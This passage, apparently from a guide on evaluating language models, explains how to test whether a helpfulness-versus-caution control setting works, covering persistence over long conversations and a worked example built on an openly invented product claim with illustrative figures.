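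Xu and colleagues caution that the judge may score fine-grained compliance incorrectly. At the third level, a tester could avoid this by searching the answer for the word "hooray".

### Long conversations

Xu and colleagues tested single questions with one concept at a time, and Ding and colleagues tested multiple choice, so neither benchmark tests whether a setting lasts through a conversation. A tester can check this by running the same script of user messages at a low and a high setting. The tester then compares the gap between the two settings at, say, the first, fifth and twentieth replies to see whether it shrinks, which would mean the control fades.

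A lasting gap could mean that the model is still following the setting or that it is copying the style of its own earlier replies. To tell these apart, the tester swaps the histories by taking the conversation produced at the high setting, changing the setting to low, and asking for the next reply. If that reply still looks like the high setting, a user who moves the control halfway through a conversation will see little change.

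### Testing an invented claim

Suppose a company sells an assistant with a helpfulness weight from 0 to 1, and the remaining weight goes to caution. The company claims that every weight gives the best available balance of the two. The tester picks five weights and 400 prompts, half of them risky enough for the weight to matter, and draws four responses per prompt at each weight. Before the sweep, the tester decides that a difference of less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale doesn't matter.

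The judge's helpfulness scores rise at every step. But the answers also grow by 50 words per step, and when the tester pads short answers, the judge's scores rise by 0.4 points per 100 added words. For simplicity, we assume the correction for length is exact. The tester also trains separate models at the three middle weights. Pairs in the last two columns give helpfulness first.

| Helpfulness weight | Judge's helpfulness score | Corrected helpfulness and caution | Separate model |
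|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | (4.0, 8.0) | Not trained |
| 0.25 | 4.2 | (4.0, 8.0) | (5.2, 7.8) |
| 0.5 | 6.2 | (5.8, 6.9) | (6.2, 6.9) |
| 0.75 | 8.0 | (7.4, 4.5) | (7.1, 5.8) |
| 1 | 8.2 | (7.4, 4.5) | Not trained |

Resampling the prompts gives an interval of ±0.15 around each step. None of 9,999 shuffles produces a range as wide as the real one. Without a weight, the model scores 5.7 for helpfulness, so the control works in both directions. The untrained model, given the same words, moves by only 0.3 points over the whole sweep. The report then has four results:

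- **Direction: passes on average.** Helpfulness never falls as its weight rises, and the intervals rule out a drop of more than 0.15. On 6% of prompts it does fall by more than the variation within a setting.
- **Calibration: falls slightly short.** No user would do better at another of the five settings. The separate models earn 0.15, 0.20 and 0.10 more weighted reward at the three middle weights.
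- **Coverage: incomplete.** The separate models at 0.25 and 0.75 reach compromises that none of the five settings offers.
- **Collapse: fails.** Five settings give three behaviours. The intervals show that 0 and 0.25 differ by less than 0.2, as do 0.75 and 1, and the separate models show that better behaviours were available at 0.25 and 0.75. At 0.5 the individual scores form a single peak, so the middle setting is probably a real compromise and not a mixture of extremes.

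The tester also replays a scripted conversation. By the tenth reply, the gap in helpfulness between the lowest and highest weights has shrunk from 3.4 points to 1.1.

The company could fairly advertise three positions for single questions. To keep advertising a continuous scale, it would have to test more weights between 0.25 and 0.75 and show that behaviour changes gradually there.
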